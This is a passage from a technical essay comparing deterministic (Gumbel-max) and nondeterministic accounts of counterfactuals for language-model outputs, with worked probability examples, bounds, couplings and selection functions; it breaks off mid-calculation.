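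An equivalent description makes this position easier to compare with the deterministic one. Before the run, someone draws a next token for every possible text, each independently of the others, and puts it in an envelope labelled with that text. As the model writes, it opens the envelope for the text it has reached. Afterwards, we know what the opened envelopes contained, and the tokens in the rest have the same probabilities as before. Beckers proves that this description and the actualized refinement give the same probability for any outcome of a single intervention, given the actual history.

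The two positions differ over how much the imagined case shares with the actual one. The Gumbel-max model uses the same noise at a given position regardless of the text, while the envelope model has separate, independent noise for every text. Beckers does not think the unopened envelopes exist. They come from writing a chance process as a deterministic one, and making them independent is a formal way to ensure that they have no influence.

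### The probability of an imagined history

Here v is the actual values of all the variables, and v\* is a complete set of imagined values. When we change the roots to r\*, Beckers splits the probability of v\* into four cases. In the table, Y is any variable that has parents, with actual value y and imagined value y\*. Its parents have actual values pa and imagined values pa\*. The first row that fits gives the probability of v\*.

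| Case | In symbols | Probability of v\* |
|---|---|---|
| The imagined history leaves out the change | v\* does not contain r\* | 0 |
| Some variable has a new value although its parents kept theirs | pa\* = pa and y\* ≠ y for some Y | 0 |
| Every variable's parents kept their values | pa\* = pa for all Y | 1 |
| All other histories | pa\* ≠ pa for at least one Y | Π P(y\* \| pa\*), over each Y with pa\* ≠ pa |

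The second case contains the distinctive assumption. Beckers bases it on the idea, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, that a counterfactual concerns the possible worlds most similar to ours. A world where the same causes produced a different result would differ from ours more than it needs to.

A very simple text generator illustrates the formula. It chooses each token based only on the token before it. Given the prompt "a", it wrote "b" and then "c". After the prompt "z", it writes "b" with probability 0.5, and after "b" it writes "c" with probability 0.2 and "d" with probability 0.8. What would it have written if the prompt had been "z"?

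The first token has a changed parent, so "b" has its ordinary probability of 0.5. If "b" appears, the second token has the same parent as in the actual run, so it must be "c" again. The sequence "b c" therefore has a counterfactual probability of 0.5, although the generator would ordinarily produce it from "z" only 10% of the time. The sequence "b d" ordinarily has a probability of 0.4, but its counterfactual probability is 0. For this generator, the actual run affects the counterfactual probabilities even under a different prompt, because the counterfactual text can return to a point that the actual text passed through.

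### Why a different prompt removes all updating

In a language model, each token depends on all the preceding text. If the prompt were different, the input to every later step would also be different, even if the model wrote the same words.

Beckers represents a prompt and its output together as a fixed number k of positions, with empty tokens filling up the unused ones. The prompt is the only root, and its tokens occupy the first positions. Every later position has a probability given all the positions before it,

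P(Tᵢ | T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁),

and the output is the complete list of tokens. The theorem states that this model satisfies the simple semantics. If the model received the prompt x and produced y, then for any different prompt x\*,

P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*),

where P\* is the counterfactual probability. The actual prompt and the actual output both drop out on the right. The proof has four steps:

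1. In the updated model, the probability of the imagined tokens t₁\*, t₂\* and so on is the product of P′(tᵢ\* | x\*, t₁\*, …, tᵢ₋₁\*) over all the generated positions.
2. The update altered only the rows that the actual run used, and each of those rows belongs to a text that begins with x.
3. Every factor in the product comes from a row for a text that begins with x\*. The actual run used none of these rows, so P′ equals P in each factor.
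4. The product is therefore the ordinary probability of the same tokens after the prompt x\*.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the update rule. Someone who thinks that a draw under one prompt is evidence about the draw under another will reject the rule, and the theorem gives them no new reason to accept it. If we do accept the rule, the theorem shows that the complicated question about a past run has the same answer as the easy question about a new one.

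The result also depends on the structure of language models. Beckers notes that it fails for Markov decision processes, the kind of sequential model that Oberst and Sontag used for their sepsis patients. In these processes, the next state depends only on the current state and treatment. If an imagined patient reaches the same state at the same time as the actual patient and receives the same treatment, the imagined patient will have the same next state, just as the simple generator had to write "c" after "b".

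### The three-token example

The update is easy to carry out in the three-token example, where the model produced token 1 under the actual prompt.

| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt, original row | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Actual prompt, updated row | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative prompt, original row | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Alternative prompt, updated row | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The probability that the model would have produced token 2 under the alternative prompt is 0.6. The Gumbel-max model gives 15/23, or about 0.65.

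The difference is small because the model produced token 1 in the example, and it is much larger when the model produced another token. If the model originally produced token 0, the Gumbel-max probability of token 2 is 0.13. If it originally produced token 2, that probability is 1. The simple semantics gives 0.6 in every case. Averaged over all occasions, the Gumbel-max model keeps the original token 56% of the time (0.3 × 20/23 + 0.3 × 1), whereas the simple semantics keeps it 30% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), the rate at which two independent draws would match.

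The simple semantics therefore doesn't always satisfy counterfactual stability. A model that produced token 2 would have switched to token 0 with probability 0.4, even though token 2's probability rose by the larger factor. Beckers considers stability an optional bias that suits some purposes, and adds it when it's wanted by ruling out certain values before the redraw.

### Temperature zero and changes in mid-output

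At a temperature of 0, every row of every table gives one token a probability of 1. Updating the rows with the actual run therefore changes nothing, and the simple semantics holds. Beckers proves more generally that if the functions in a structural causal model ignore the noise, there is a nondeterministic model with the same ordinary and counterfactual probabilities.

Beckers discusses language models only for changes to the prompt, but the general definition also covers a change to a token in the middle of an output. Tokens before the change keep their values because their parents are the same as in the actual run. The intervention sets the changed token. All later tokens have the changed token among their parents, so they have their ordinary probabilities given the altered text.

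In the exchange about favourite colours, changing "blue" to "purple" keeps the words before it and makes the model sample everything after it again. Chatzi and colleagues reject this kind of continuation because it uses fresh random draws, but it is a valid answer under the nondeterministic definition. Under that definition, there is no fact about how the old draws would have turned out after "purple", so using fresh draws does not make the answer wrong.

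Now suppose that we set the token to "blue", its actual value. No variable's parents change value, so the rest of the reply stays the same with probability 1. Beckers proves in general that setting a variable to its actual value leaves all other variables unchanged. Researchers in causal inference call this property consistency and consider it fundamental.

Not every nondeterministic theory preserves the actual outcome when an intervention sets a variable to the value it already had. Fausto Barbero, whose work partly prompted Beckers's, holds fixed only the variables that are not downstream of the intervention. If Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads, then in Barbero's theory it might have landed tails if she had tossed it. Beckers objects that this is a prediction about what may happen if Alice tosses again. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023)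 defends Barbero's version because it preserves the predictive power of causal statements, and suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals are closer to Lewis's. The dispute is narrow for a language model. Both theories redraw the entire output if the first word of the prompt is changed, but if the prompt stays the same, Barbero's theory redraws the output and Beckers's preserves it.

### The same probabilities with different meanings

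Pearl's hierarchy collapses when the probabilities on a lower layer determine those on a higher one. The theorem describes an extreme case, in which a language model's associational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities for a new prompt are all equal.

Beckers argues that the simple semantics does not replace the counterfactual question with the interventional one, using a distinction from the philosophy of language. The two distributions have the same extension, because they assign the same probabilities, but different intensions, because those probabilities are about different things. In the three-token example, one 0.6 is how often the model produces token 2 when it receives the alternative prompt, while the other describes what might have happened with that prompt on a particular past occasion when the model actually received a different one.

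Interventional and counterfactual questions have different answers when the prompt is the actual one. If we run the model on that prompt again, token 1 has a probability of 0.4. If we ask what the model would have produced on the original occasion given the same prompt, token 1 has a probability of 1, because the model did produce it. A theory that merely renamed the interventional question would give 0.4 both times. Still, the difference is small, since people hardly ever ask counterfactual questions about an unchanged prompt. For the questions they do ask, a critic can fairly object that the actual output has become irrelevant, even though taking it into account was supposed to distinguish counterfactual questions. Beckers accepts this irrelevance and presents it as a discovery about language models that follows from their structure.

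The nondeterministic position makes counterfactuals easier to generate. To find out what a model might have written for another prompt, we run it on that prompt. We don't need recorded states of the random number generator or the logits that hindsight Gumbel sampling requires, and the method works with either top-k or top-p sampling. Anyone who can use a commercial model can therefore generate counterfactuals for it, even if the company reveals nothing about how it works. The method also applies to old conversations, as long as the same model is still available with the same settings. Beckers treats a model at a different temperature as, in effect, a different model.

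A single run gives one of the outputs the model could have produced. Estimating the probability of each output takes repeated runs, and the number needed depends on the kind of answer. If the true probability of an answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question is 0.6, an estimate from 1,000 runs will usually be within about three percentage points of it. For an essay, the chance of seeing the same text twice is negligible, so we can collect examples of what the model might have written but cannot estimate the probability of each text by counting.

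### A longer prompt that the model has already continued

The update depends on whether the imagined parents exactly match the actual ones, so its results can change abruptly when a match appears or disappears. The papers do not work out the cases below, but the calculations follow directly from their definitions.

Suppose a model received the prompt "A" and wrote 1 and then 2, and that its probability of writing 2 after "A 1" is 0.3. If the prompt had been "A 1" instead, the simple semantics would give token 2 its ordinary probability of 0.3, because the prompt is different. But if a token's parents are just the tokens before it, the parents of token 2 have the same values as in the actual run, where the model wrote 2. The actualized refinement therefore gives token 2 a probability of 1, and the rest of the output also stays the same.

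The third step of the proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the actual run never passed through a text beginning with the new prompt. That holds if the two prompts differ somewhere within the length of the shorter one, but here the new prompt is the old one followed by what the model actually wrote.

One solution is to state the theorem with an exception for such prompts. The other is to add an arrow from the prompt as a whole to every token. The prompts "A" and "A 1" are then different values of a parent, even where the text so far is the same, and the theorem holds without exception. The extra arrow is justified because the second position holds a user's token under the prompt "A 1" and a sampled token under "A", so a graph that covers both prompts has to let that position depend directly on the prompt.

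However, the arrow has no effect on any probability beyond the end of both prompts, because the network computes the same distribution from the same text wherever the user stopped typing. Beckers allows such arrows, since a parent in this framework need not make a difference. The drawback is that two graphs can imply the same result for every possible experiment on those later tokens yet give different values, 0.3 and 1, for the counterfactual probability.

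The deterministic position has a similar problem. Chatzi and colleagues number the noise values from the start of the output. If we treat "A 1" as a new prompt, the next token gets the first noise value, which was originally used for the token 1. If we treat it as the old prompt followed by its first output token, unchanged, the next token gets the second noise value, and 2 appears again. This ambiguity seldom arises in chat systems, because hidden markers separate the user's words from the model's, so moving words from one side to the other changes the text. It can arise when a developer gives a model the beginning of its own reply to continue.

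### When the next-token distribution is a variable

Nondeterministic models can differ in whether they include a step between the text and the next token. Without the noise, the equations that Chatzi and colleagues use make the next-token distribution Dᵢ the token's only parent. Beckers omits Dᵢ and draws arrows directly from the earlier tokens to the next one.

Beckers gives an example to show how strong an assumption counterfactual stability is, and it also brings out the difference. A model receives one of two prompts and outputs a number from 1 to 1,000, with all the numbers equally likely under both prompts. It received one prompt and output 1. Under the simple semantics, the probability that it would have output 1 under the other prompt is one in a thousand. Under counterfactual stability, that probability is 1, because no number is more likely under the other prompt.

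If the model also includes the distribution as a variable between the prompt and the number, the number's parent keeps its value, because the two prompts produce exactly the same distribution. The actualized refinement then requires the same number again. The nondeterministic model therefore gives the same answer that stability gives, without adding stability to the model.

The agreement disappears if the distributions differ at all. Suppose that under the other prompt, the number 1 has a probability of 0.000999 and the number 2 a probability of 0.001001, while the others stay at 0.001. Because the parent now has a new value, the model redraws the number.

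| Model | Probability of 1 again, equal distributions | Probability of 1 again, slightly different distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic, prompt → number | 0.001 | 0.000999 |
| Nondeterministic, prompt → distribution → number | 1 | 0.000999 |
| Gumbel-max | 1 | 0.999 |

When the distribution is in the graph, changing two of the probabilities by one part in a million lowers the answer from 100% to almost zero. In the Gumbel-max model, the same change lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. In the race, the number 1 now takes 0.1% longer to finish, so only a competitor that was very close behind overtakes it.

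Excluding the next-token distribution from the causal graph is hard to justify. Beckers requires the variables in a causal model to represent real properties that someone could, in principle, set independently of one another. The distribution easily meets this standard, since the software computes it as a list of numbers that a programmer can overwrite. Beckers also describes generation as two processes, one that produces the distribution and one that samples from it. Including the distribution in a nondeterministic model can change the probability of a counterfactual from 0.001 to 1, but it has no effect on counterfactuals in a structural causal model, because the token remains the same function of the text and the noise.

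If we stipulated the shorter graph, the theorem would also hold for these prompts. The choice makes little difference in practice, because in a real network two different prompts will rarely give exactly the same probabilities for 100,000 tokens, except where one token is certain and a redraw would produce it anyway. But computers store probabilities with limited precision, so with the longer graph, rounding the last digit could determine whether the model would certainly have written the same word or would have drawn a new one.

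## Whether the model's probabilities fix the counterfactual answer

The deterministic and nondeterministic representations both reproduce a language model's next-token probabilities exactly, but they give different answers about what the model would have written on a past occasion if its input had been different. The probabilities alone therefore do not determine the answer. They do rule out some answers, and they rule out more when the model gave most of the probability to a few tokens.

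### Two outputs and four kinds of noise

Beckers shows the problem with a model that has two prompts and two possible outputs. Suppose it answers "yes" with probability 0.3 after prompt A and 0.5 after prompt B, and otherwise answers "no". In a deterministic representation, the noise determines the answer to each prompt. There are four possible combinations of answers, so a noise variable with four values can represent every function that could produce these probabilities. Balke and Pearl call this a response-function variable, because each value specifies an output for every input.

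| Answer to A | Answer to B | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.3 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| no | no | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.3 |

Both causal models give the right probabilities. In each, the probabilities of the rows with "yes" after A add up to 0.3, and those of the rows with "yes" after B add up to 0.5.

Suppose that the language model received prompt A and answered "yes". In model 1, only the first row fits, so the answer to B would certainly have been "no". In model 2, only the last row fits, so the answer to B would certainly have been "yes". Mixing the two models in different proportions gives every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1. Running the language model more often cannot show which mixture is correct, because each run shows its answer to only one prompt.

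### How far the probabilities narrow the answer

Other probabilities allow a narrower range of counterfactual answers. Suppose a model wrote token a, which had probability p under the actual prompt, and token b has probability q under a different prompt. Let r be the probability of drawing noise that leads to a under the actual prompt and to b under the other. The counterfactual probability of b is r/p.

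Noise that leads to both tokens cannot be more probable than noise that leads to either one, so r is at most the smaller of p and q. The probability of noise that leads to at least one of them is p + q − r, which cannot exceed 1, so r is at least p + q − 1. Dividing by p gives

max(0, p + q − 1)/p ≤ P(b under the new prompt, given a under the old) ≤ min(p, q)/p.

For any p and q, some deterministic model reaches each end of this range.

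In Balke and Pearl's party example, Ann and Bob both stayed away, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had. Bob does the same as Ann 90% of the time, whether she comes or stays away, so p and q are both 0.9. The probability that he would have come must then lie in a narrow range, between 89% and 100%. Balke and Pearl describe two explanations for the times when Ann comes and Bob doesn't. If Bob is sometimes ill, the answer is 90%. If this happens only when he is angry with Ann, and he then always does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because an angry Bob would have come when Ann stayed away, so his absence shows that he was not angry.

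A language model that is nearly certain of its next token resembles Bob. But the lower bound is 0 whenever p + q is at most 1, and the upper bound is 1 whenever b is at least as likely under the new prompt as a was under the old. In the three-token example, p is 0.4 and q is 0.6, so the range runs from 0 to 1 and the model's probabilities do not constrain how likely it is that the model would have produced token 2.

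The upper bound can be informative even for long texts, if we treat the whole text as a single outcome. If a text is a hundred times less likely under the new prompt, the probability that the model would have written the same text is at most 1%. This holds for every deterministic representation, including those designed to keep the text the same.

### One random number and six vocabulary orders

Inverse transform sampling, an ordinary way of drawing a token, produces disagreements as large as those from Models 1 and 2, which may look contrived. It lists the tokens in a fixed order and gives each one an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the token's probability. It then draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose interval contains u. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep the same u and recompute the intervals from the new probabilities.

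In the three-token example, the actual prompt gives tokens 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the alternative prompt gives them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. If the tokens are in numerical order, u must have been between 0.3 and 0.7 for the model to produce token 1. Under the alternative prompt, values of u below 0.4 produce token 0 and values above 0.4 produce token 2, so three quarters of the range from 0.3 to 0.7 leads to token 2. The same calculation applies to the other five orders.

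| Order of tokens | u that gives token 1 under the actual prompt | u that gives token 2 under the alternative prompt | Counterfactual probability of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.75 |

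Every row uses the same language model, prompts and sampling method. Only the numbering of the vocabulary differs, and it changes the answer from impossible to certain, even though renumbering the tokens does not change the probability of any text.

### What counterfactual stability leaves open

Chatzi and colleagues narrow the choice by asking for counterfactual stability, which excludes some functions but leaves many others.

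In the three-token example, token 2 has the largest factor, so stability requires a model that produced token 2 to produce it again under the alternative prompt. This accounts for 0.3 of the 0.6 probability that token 2 has under that prompt. The remaining 0.3 must come from occasions on which the model produced token 0 or token 1. Stability allows both switches and does not specify their proportions. The probability that a model that produced token 1 would have produced token 2 is therefore 0 if all of the remaining 0.3 comes from token 0, and 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, if it all comes from token 1. Every value between 0 and 0.75 is compatible with stability.

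The Gumbel-max model's 15/23 falls within this range. The simple semantics' 0.6 does too, so a stable deterministic model could agree with the simple semantics about token 1 while disagreeing about the other two tokens. Inverse transform sampling also satisfies stability for this pair of prompts under four of the six vocabulary orders, those with token 2 at either end. These orders give 0 or 0.75, the two ends of the range. When token 2 is in the middle, inverse transform sampling sometimes replaces it with token 0, which violates stability.

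Oberst and Sontag left open whether the Gumbel-max model was the only stable one. Haugh and Singal (2022) show in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that it is not. They also argue, using an example in which a patient's condition can turn out bad, better or best, that stability can permit outcomes it seems designed to exclude.

| Outcome | Probability without treatment | Probability with treatment |
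|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Treatment lowers the probability of that outcome by a third and leaves the probability of a bad outcome unchanged, so stability does not rule out that the patient would have done badly if treated. The Gumbel-max model gives this a probability of 2/33, or about 6%.

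Stability compares only how much each probability changed, and does not take into account that "bad" is worse than "better". Inverse transform sampling can do so if we list the outcomes from bad to best. The same patient would then have stayed at "better" with probability 2/3 and moved to "best" with probability 1/3, with no chance of a bad outcome. Dependence on order is an advantage here, although it is a defect when tokens are numbered arbitrarily. A few language model outputs, such as star ratings, have a natural order, but most words do not.

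### Choosing a mechanism for a purpose

If the aim is to keep the original token, we might look for a function that does so as often as the probabilities allow. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* using couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution over actual and counterfactual outputs whose marginals are the model's output distributions for the two prompts. A function and its noise distribution together determine a coupling for each pair of prompts. A coupling is maximal if no other coupling makes the two outputs match more often.

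The Gumbel-max model is not maximal. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that it produces token i under both prompts with probability

1 / (1 + Σ max(p(j)/p(i), q(j)/q(i))),

where the sum runs over the other tokens j, and p and q are the two next-token distributions. For token 0 in the three-token example, this is 1/(1 + 4/3 + 3/2), or about 0.26. A maximal coupling would reach 0.3, the smaller of token 0's two probabilities. The shortfall has a limit: a maximal coupling never keeps the original token more than twice as often as the Gumbel-max model does.

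Lorberbom and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no single function gives a maximal coupling for every pair of distributions. Suppose, for example, that one prompt gives "red" or "green" with equal probability, a second gives "red" or "blue", and a third gives "green" or "blue". Each pair of prompts has one colour in common, and a maximal coupling must produce that colour under both prompts or under neither. If the noise gives "red" under the first prompt, it must also give "red" under the second. Since it doesn't give "blue" under the second, it can't give "blue" under the third, so it gives "green" there. But then it must also give "green" under the first prompt, which contradicts the assumption that it gives "red".

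The rule "stay as close as possible to what the model wrote" therefore does not define a deterministic representation. Any function will be less close than possible for some pairs of prompts, and someone has to choose which pairs.

Lorberbom and colleagues make that decision by training. Their function first draws a hidden category independently of the prompt. A neural network gives each category its own distribution over the outcomes, constrained so that these distributions average to the correct probabilities. The Gumbel-max method then picks an outcome from the drawn category's distribution. The user supplies a criterion, and training adjusts the network to meet it. In one set of tests, each outcome carried a numerical reward, and the goal was to minimize the variation in the difference between the actual and counterfactual rewards.

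| Method | Variance when the reward rises with the outcome's number | Variance when the reward has no regular order |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 16.51 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-max | 14.02 | 0.50 |
| Inverse transform sampling | 8.14 | 0.91 |
| Learned function | 8.76 | 0.21 |
| Best possible coupling | 8.14 | 0.11 |

Inverse transform sampling does as well as any coupling can when the order of the outcomes matches the rewards, and the learned function comes fairly close to that optimum. When the order doesn't match, the learned function is the best of the four methods, and inverse transform sampling does worse than independent draws.

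Low variance is a good reason to choose a function when the aim is to estimate an average difference between two prompts or treatments. Every coupling gives the same average difference, so a poor choice only increases the number of samples needed. But low variance isn't evidence of what would have happened on one occasion. Lorberbom and colleagues accept that no experiment can confirm or reject the choice, and they leave modellers responsible for picking a suitable criterion.

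### Reporting a range

Another response is to report the whole range of answers. Haugh and Singal consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for routine scans. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived with the scans. Haugh and Singal treat the links between actual and counterfactual outcomes as unknowns, then search for the values consistent with the known probabilities that give her the highest and lowest chances of survival.

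A user who believes the mechanism is stable can add that assumption by setting the probabilities of the combinations it forbids to zero. This can narrow the range but not widen it, and the narrower range may be wrong if the real mechanism is not stable. The assumption may also have little effect. For example, it did not change the lower bound for a patient who had one negative scan and then no screening until she died.

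The search takes a lot of computation. In the cancer model, which has only seven states and seven possible test results, the general formulas allow for more than 10⁴¹ unknowns. Removing impossible combinations cuts this to about 16,000, and histories of ten periods then took around two hours to solve. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives bounds for Markov decision processes like the one for sepsis patients. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends this approach to cases where the ordinary probabilities are also uncertain, and replaces the search with formulas. It uses the bounds to find the fewest action changes that would have achieved a desired average result under every causal model that fits.

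A range is useful for a question like the court's, or for a language model that answers "yes" or "no", but much less useful for rewriting a story. A text generator has to pick one token before it can compute the next distribution, and a range of 0 to 0.75 does not determine which one. For long outputs, each uncertain token also leads to different later texts, each with its own range.

### One noise variable for every text

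The nondeterministic representation gives a single answer without requiring a choice of function or vocabulary order, which Beckers presents as an advantage. In the example with "yes" and "no", the counterfactual probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 under a deterministic representation. The nondeterministic representation fixes it at 0.5, the ordinary probability for prompt B.

But the probabilities are the same in both representations, so the extra precision must come from an assumption. We can find it by writing the sealed envelopes described earlier as a structural causal model. Let the noise variable N(s) be the token in the envelope for text s, independent of all the others, so that

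next token after s = N(s).

Pearl's three steps apply directly to this model. In the three-token example, we infer by abduction that N(actual prompt) was token 1. The variables are independent, so this does not change the distribution of N(alternative prompt), and token 2 still has a probability of 0.6.

Beckers's proof that this model matches the actualized refinement covers only a single imagined change. The two can differ when a question combines several counterfactuals. In the earlier example, noise variables give probability 0 to the claim that the language model would have answered "yes" to B and would also have answered "no" to B. Beckers's earlier theory treats the two statements separately, so it multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 0.25.

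Galhotra and Halpern reach the same numbers by a different construction, which assigns each complete rule from inputs to outputs the product of its separate probabilities. The four rows of the first table get 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "yes" then "no", 0.35 for "no" then "yes", 0.35 for "no" twice and 0.15 for "yes" twice. These numbers form a third causal model, which fits the language model's probabilities exactly as well as models 1 and 2.

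In Haugh and Singal's notation, each combination of parent values has its own noise variable, uniform between 0 and 1, and the rival answers differ in how these variables are related. If they are independent, as in the nondeterministic representation, learning one gives no information about the others. If they are always equal, as in inverse transform sampling, all texts in effect share one number. Other relationships give other answers. The numerical dispute between the two representations is therefore about whether and how different texts share noise.

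### The case for and against independence

The graph of a language model does not determine whether the model's probabilities fix the counterfactual answer. Galhotra and Halpern distinguish independence between different variables, which is equivalent to the ordinary assumptions behind a causal Bayesian network, from independence between the rows of one variable's probability table. For a language model, the ordinary assumptions make the noise at one position independent of the noise at another, which Chatzi and colleagues also accept. Independence between rows is the further claim that, at the same position, the draw after one text is independent of the draw that would have followed a different text.

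Beckers defends this claim by appealing to causal completeness, which leaves nothing that could link the draws after two different texts. Beckers also cites earlier authors who assumed the same independence, including the statistician Philip Dawid, a leading critic of counterfactuals. In a recent example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, someone playing Russian roulette spins the cylinder and fires either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. They treat the result the player would get with one gun as independent of the result with the other.

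Suppose the player used the first gun and survived. Under independence, the second gun would have killed them with probability 1/7. Under stability, they would certainly have survived, because the larger gun makes survival more likely. The general bounds allow any probability of death from 0 to 6/35, or about 17%. Independence is convincing here because the guns have separate cylinders, and spinning one gives no information about how the other would land.

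A defender of shared noise can reply that a language model uses one sampler for every text, with a different distribution each time, rather than a separate cylinder for each text. If the sampler's state would have been the same under another prompt, then the parents in Beckers's graph are incomplete, and independence fails. The next-token probabilities don't determine whether the sampler has such a state.

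Defenders of the deterministic view can also object that the probabilities alone do not establish independence. Someone who knows two coins' probabilities but not whether they are glued together does not know that the coins are independent. Likewise, someone who knows only a language model's probabilities should report the range from 0 to 1 for token 2, because answering 0.6 requires a reason to think that there is no link. Beckers replies that the range describes our ignorance about which noise variables are the right ones, and that if the draw is a basic chance event, there are no such variables to be ignorant about. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the nondeterministic view of the draw, so the single answer cannot also be used to support that view.

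The six vocabulary orders give the nondeterministic side a better argument. What a model would have written should not depend on how its developers numbered the tokens, and under the simple semantics it doesn't. But at least two other methods also ignore the numbering, and all three give different answers. One is the Gumbel-max model. The other is a sampler that shuffles the vocabulary before each draw, uses inverse transform sampling, and keeps both the shuffled order and the random number for the counterfactual. Its answer for token 2 is the average of the six rows of the table, which is 7/12, or about 0.58. To choose between the three methods, we need to know what, if anything, the draws after different texts have in common.

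## Whether closeness to the actual output can be had without noise variables

People who use the Gumbel-max model usually want counterfactual texts that stay close to the original, so they use the same noise for the actual and counterfactual texts. Beckers argues that they can get this closeness without noise variables by making it part of the question. They would then ask what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had still been close to the original.

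### Restricting the possible outcomes

Beckers expresses closeness with a selection function. For each variable, the function takes the variable's actual value, its parents' actual values, and its parents' values in the imagined case, and returns the set of values the variable may take in the imagined case. This set must always contain the variable's actual value, and it must contain nothing else if the parents keep their actual values.

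To get the restricted counterfactual distribution, we start from the ordinary probabilities for the imagined parents, remove the values outside the set, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. If X took the value x when its parents had the values pa, then

P′(X | pa\*) = P(X | pa\*, X is in S(x, pa, pa\*)),

where S is the selection function. The probability of a whole imagined history is again a product over the variables. When the parents do not change, only the actual value remains and has probability 1, as in the actualized refinement.

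The unrestricted selection function allows every value whenever the parents differ, so for a different prompt it gives the simple semantics. The counterfactually stable selection function allows the actual token and any token whose probability rises by a larger factor than the actual token's. In the three-token example, it allows tokens 0 and 2 if the model produced token 0, but only token 2 if the model produced token 2.

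For a longer text, we can apply the stable function at each position. We run the network on the original text and on the new text, compare the two next-token distributions, remove the tokens that stability rules out, and draw from the rest. Beckers points out that this works with any sampling method because it uses only the model's probabilities. When a company does not reveal those probabilities, Beckers suggests estimating them from repeated runs. As with the simple semantics, such estimation is practical for multiple-choice answers but not for essays. For long texts, stable selection therefore needs much the same access to the model as hindsight Gumbel sampling.

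### Selecting distant outputs

Closeness to the actual output is the wrong bias for some purposes. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a very different output. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected a job application might change one detail at a time to see which leads to acceptance. A method that favours outputs close to the original makes such changes harder to find.

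For this purpose, Beckers proposes allowing an output y′ under the new prompt x\* only if

d(y′, y)/d(x\*, x) ≥ ε and P(y | x) ≤ P(y′ | x\*).

Here x and y are the actual prompt and output, d measures the distance between two texts, and ε is a threshold greater than 1. The outputs must differ by more than the prompts do, and the new output must be at least as likely given its prompt as y is given x. The user chooses d and ε to suit the task.

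This formula does not meet Beckers's definition of a selection function, which requires the selected set to contain the actual output. An output is at distance zero from itself, so the formula always excludes the actual output. The set can also be empty. If the model rejected the application with probability 0.9 and the new prompt gives acceptance a probability of only 0.8, neither answer qualifies, and there is nothing to rescale.

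The formula can still help find candidate explanations, but we cannot use the restricted distribution to measure how good they are. Suppose rejection had a probability of 0.6 under the original prompt, and the new prompt gives acceptance a probability of 0.6. If acceptance is far enough from rejection to qualify, it is the only output left, so its probability in the restricted distribution is 1. Beckers suggests judging an explanation by whether a distant output is likely enough, which requires the unrestricted probability, 0.6.

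### Where the extra tilt comes from

Beckers uses the three-token example to compare the nondeterministic semantics with the Gumbel-max model. The full version of the example has a third prompt that always leads to token 2. In every row, the model actually received the first prompt and produced token 1. Each cell lists the probabilities of tokens 0, 1 and 2.

| Imagined prompt | Ordinary probabilities | Gumbel-max | Nondeterministic |
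|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Alternative prompt | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.35, 0, 0.65 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |
| Third prompt | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last column is the same with or without the stable restriction, because the restriction removes only tokens that were already impossible. Both methods therefore satisfy stability here but disagree about token 2. Beckers concludes that the Gumbel-max model imposes constraints beyond stability, describes them as "lacking a clear motivation", and attributes them to treating a language model as deterministic.

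*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, where the example first appeared, also calls the 0.65 unintuitive, but shows that a deterministic model can avoid it by satisfying a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the imagined case than it ordinarily is, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be more likely. After token 1 appears, token 0 can therefore have a probability of at most 0.4, and token 2 at most 0.6. Token 1 is impossible under the alternative prompt, so the other two probabilities must add up to 1, which requires both to be at their maximum. Every deterministic model that satisfies the condition therefore gives token 2 a probability of exactly 0.6.

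### Averaging over what the model might have written

Suppose a model receives the same prompt many times, and each time we ask what it would have produced under an alternative prompt. If the answers describe the model's behaviour, their average should match its ordinary distribution for the alternative prompt:

Σ P(y | x) × P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*),

where the sum runs over every output y that the model might actually have produced. Counterfactual distributions that pass this test form a coupling with the actual outputs. Beckers does not apply the test to stable selection, but the definitions determine the result.

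Take the earlier example in which token A rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and token B falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If the model produced A, stable selection allows only A. If it produced B, both tokens remain, and A has its ordinary probability of 0.7. The average probability of A is

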